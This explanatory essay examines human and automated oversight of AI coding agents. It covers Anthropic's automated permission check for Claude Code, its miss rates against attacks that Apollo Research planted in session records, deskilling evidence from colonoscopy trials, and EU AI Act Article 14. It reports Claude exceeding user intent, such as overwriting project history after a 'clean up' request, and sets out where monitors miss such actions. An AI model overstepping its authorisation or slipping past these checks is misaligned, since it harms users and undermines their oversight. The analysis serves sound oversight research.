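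Programmers can't write the code themselves before looking at the agent's version, but they could write down which files the agent should change and what must still work afterwards. Software could then flag any difference between that list and what the agent did. This would take a minute or two and keep the programmer's judgment somewhat independent of the agent's, though it would catch only the kinds of error the programmer had thought to rule out.

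### Handing approval to an automated check

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for another approach or asks the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on several of those plans.

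Anthropic's earlier account of the system, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains how it works. The agent can normally read files, and edit those inside the project, without approval. For most other actions, a fast filter gives a yes or no, and a slower review with written reasoning rechecks anything the filter flags. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence the verdict.

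Anthropic's main reason for the automated check is that people weren't reviewing commands reliably. Its testers missed most of the dangerous commands in the permission-prompt experiment. In addition, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions altogether or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, so for them the alternative to an automated check was often no check at all. Anthropic also reports that the check performed equally well however long the session lasted, and that business customers who adopted it produced about 25% more proposed code changes. The increase is a commercial reason for the check as well as a convenience for users, though some of it may have occurred because keener teams adopted the check first.

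An automated check is easier to improve than a person's attention. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the check. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

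The check still makes serious mistakes. In the earlier account, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

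Even at a 17% miss rate, the check lets through far fewer harmful actions than the testers, who missed 86%. The agent would have to attempt about five times as many harmful actions before users were worse off, though this is only a rough estimate because the two rates come from different sets of actions. The comparison is also with inattentive people. Anthropic concedes that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

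The main worry about this response is that users will come to rely on the check as they once relied on the agent. They no longer see most actions, so they are unlikely to notice what the check misses. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user, who may have spent the past hour on something else. These prompts are rarer than the old ones and more likely to concern something dangerous, which might make people look harder. The 13.6% catch rate therefore can't be used as a forecast for the new prompts, and the developer needs to run another pilot.

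A blind spot in the check also affects every customer at once, whereas a careless reviewer affects only their own work. The danger is greatest if the check shares the agent's blind spots. Ghanem proposes a way to measure this:

Coincident-failure ratio = checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors ÷ its miss rate on independently planted errors

A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. Anthropic's figures give a crude estimate of about 1.5, since the check missed 17% of Claude's real excesses and 11% of the commands planted in the experiment. But the ratio could easily be 1, because Anthropic changed the check between the two tests, the planted commands were more obviously dangerous, and the interval for the 17% includes 11%.

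Ghanem's broader claim, that AI systems with shared origins fail together when they build, defend and test software, is still a hypothesis. If it is right, adding simpler tools that follow fixed rules to the check would help, because for the errors they cover, these tools don't share a model's blind spots.

### Keeping people able to do the work

People who stop doing a task may lose the skill they need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.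 The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The researchers didn't assign patients or periods at random, so AI may not be the cause. Patients examined without AI after its introduction could have differed from those examined before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in a comment for Science Media Centre UK, republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), that the total number of colonoscopies had also risen from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have found fewer growths even if AI had never been introduced.

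A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
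| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's change from before to after was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. But the 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among trainees taught with AI, though it covered only six endoscopists.

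Colonoscopy may also be a mild test of skill loss, because the doctor still has to steer the instrument and look at the screen while the AI is running. A lawyer who delegates a contract may stop drafting altogether, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that delegated work will lead to as little skill loss as in the Norwegian trial.

Regular work without AI is the simplest protection, and it also provides the record of unaided skill. How much it affects patients depends on the doctor's experience. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so their patients would have lost little if they had worked without it. Inexperienced doctors found polyps in nearly eight more examinations per hundred with it. Reliably detecting a fall in unaided skill like the Polish one would take more than 800 unaided examinations in each period, so a hospital would have to track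 a whole department rather than each doctor.

### Narrowing what the system may do

If people can't catch enough of a system's errors, the developer can stop it from making the worst ones. Anthropic does this for a few actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. Its automated check is designed never to approve these actions, so a user who wants one has to leave the mode that uses the check or run the command personally.

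In the worked example, raising the catch rate from 13% back to 35% would cut the errors that get through by a quarter. Blocking a quarter of the harmful actions would achieve the same if they were as hard to catch as the rest, and it wouldn't depend on anyone's attention. Ghanem lists five things to consider when deciding how much freedom to allow: how serious the consequences are, whether people can reverse them, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify it, and whether an attacker might interfere. Actions that are irreversible, hard to verify, and can safely wait are good candidates to forbid.

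Users lose the benefits of any use a developer forbids, and some will find a way around the limit. Claude Code users who disliked permission prompts wrote broad rules to avoid them, and employees who can't use an approved tool for a task may turn to an unapproved one that keeps no records. After restricting a use, a developer should therefore check whether the blocked work has stopped or moved elsewhere.

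### Does agent design wear down oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the usual ways of building and using agents weaken the oversight they depend on, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while also judging the agent's steps, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. They fall back on quick judgements and practise the underlying work less, so they are badly prepared to step in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

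The new part of their argument is a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, a tired user's approval counts as a success. Even if nobody intends it, training could then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and these would make the next user even less careful.

They want developers to treat overseers' needs as seriously as the agent's capability. Their proposals include pauses before important actions, breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. The critics they answer make three objections:

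- People will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.
- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help but point out that tired people don't read them, and that no interface can fix a schedule with too few breaks.
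- Better-aligned models will need less oversight. They answer that such models don't exist yet, and that training on approvals from worn-out users could make the problem worse.

Their case is strongest for the short term, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weaker. They rely partly on people's own reports and on an early study of brain activity during essay writing. The Norwegian trial found no loss, and Ancker and colleagues saw no decline in clinicians' responses to new reminders over the months. The feedback loop is only a hypothesis, but developers could test it by tracking whether an agent's messages become more confident and easier to skim as users tire. Before training on users' approvals, developers could also compare them with how often users catch planted errors.

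Another possible reply is that a good design would stop asking people to do what they do badly. Anthropic's change of default follows this reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits on what needs approval, so the two positions are closer than they look. They differ more on the user's role once users no longer approve each step. Mitchell and colleagues would still want users to keep up the skill and awareness to intervene, and automated checks don't help them do that.

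### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses this problem by requiring companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing them must be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

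A provider could arguably meet the Act's awareness requirement with a warning and some training, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty should fall on the organisation using the system, either instead of the provider or as well as it. That organisation controls workload and targets, which contribute to the bias. The Act requires it to appoint competent overseers but doesn't give it the duty concerning awareness. Enforcement would also be difficult, because proving that a reviewer was biased usually requires knowing the right decision. Planted errors would help, since whoever plants them knows the right answer.

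Article 14 was due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A provider that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Commission may limit Article 14 for some regulated products where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

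The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias. A standard could go further and require a measured catch rate.

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind protect people at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. When people override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. He also argues that the rules can legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When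 something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the officials who chose the algorithm.

Green proposes instead that agencies fix a flawed system or stop using it, and that institutions be responsible for oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Weak oversight can still be worth keeping, because a reviewer who catches 13% of harmful decisions spares some people from them, but it doesn't justify using the system. If staff catch 4 of 30 planted errors and the agency still cites their review as its main safeguard, it is using them to justify a flawed system, as Green describes, and disciplining them for the 26 errors they missed would misplace the blame.
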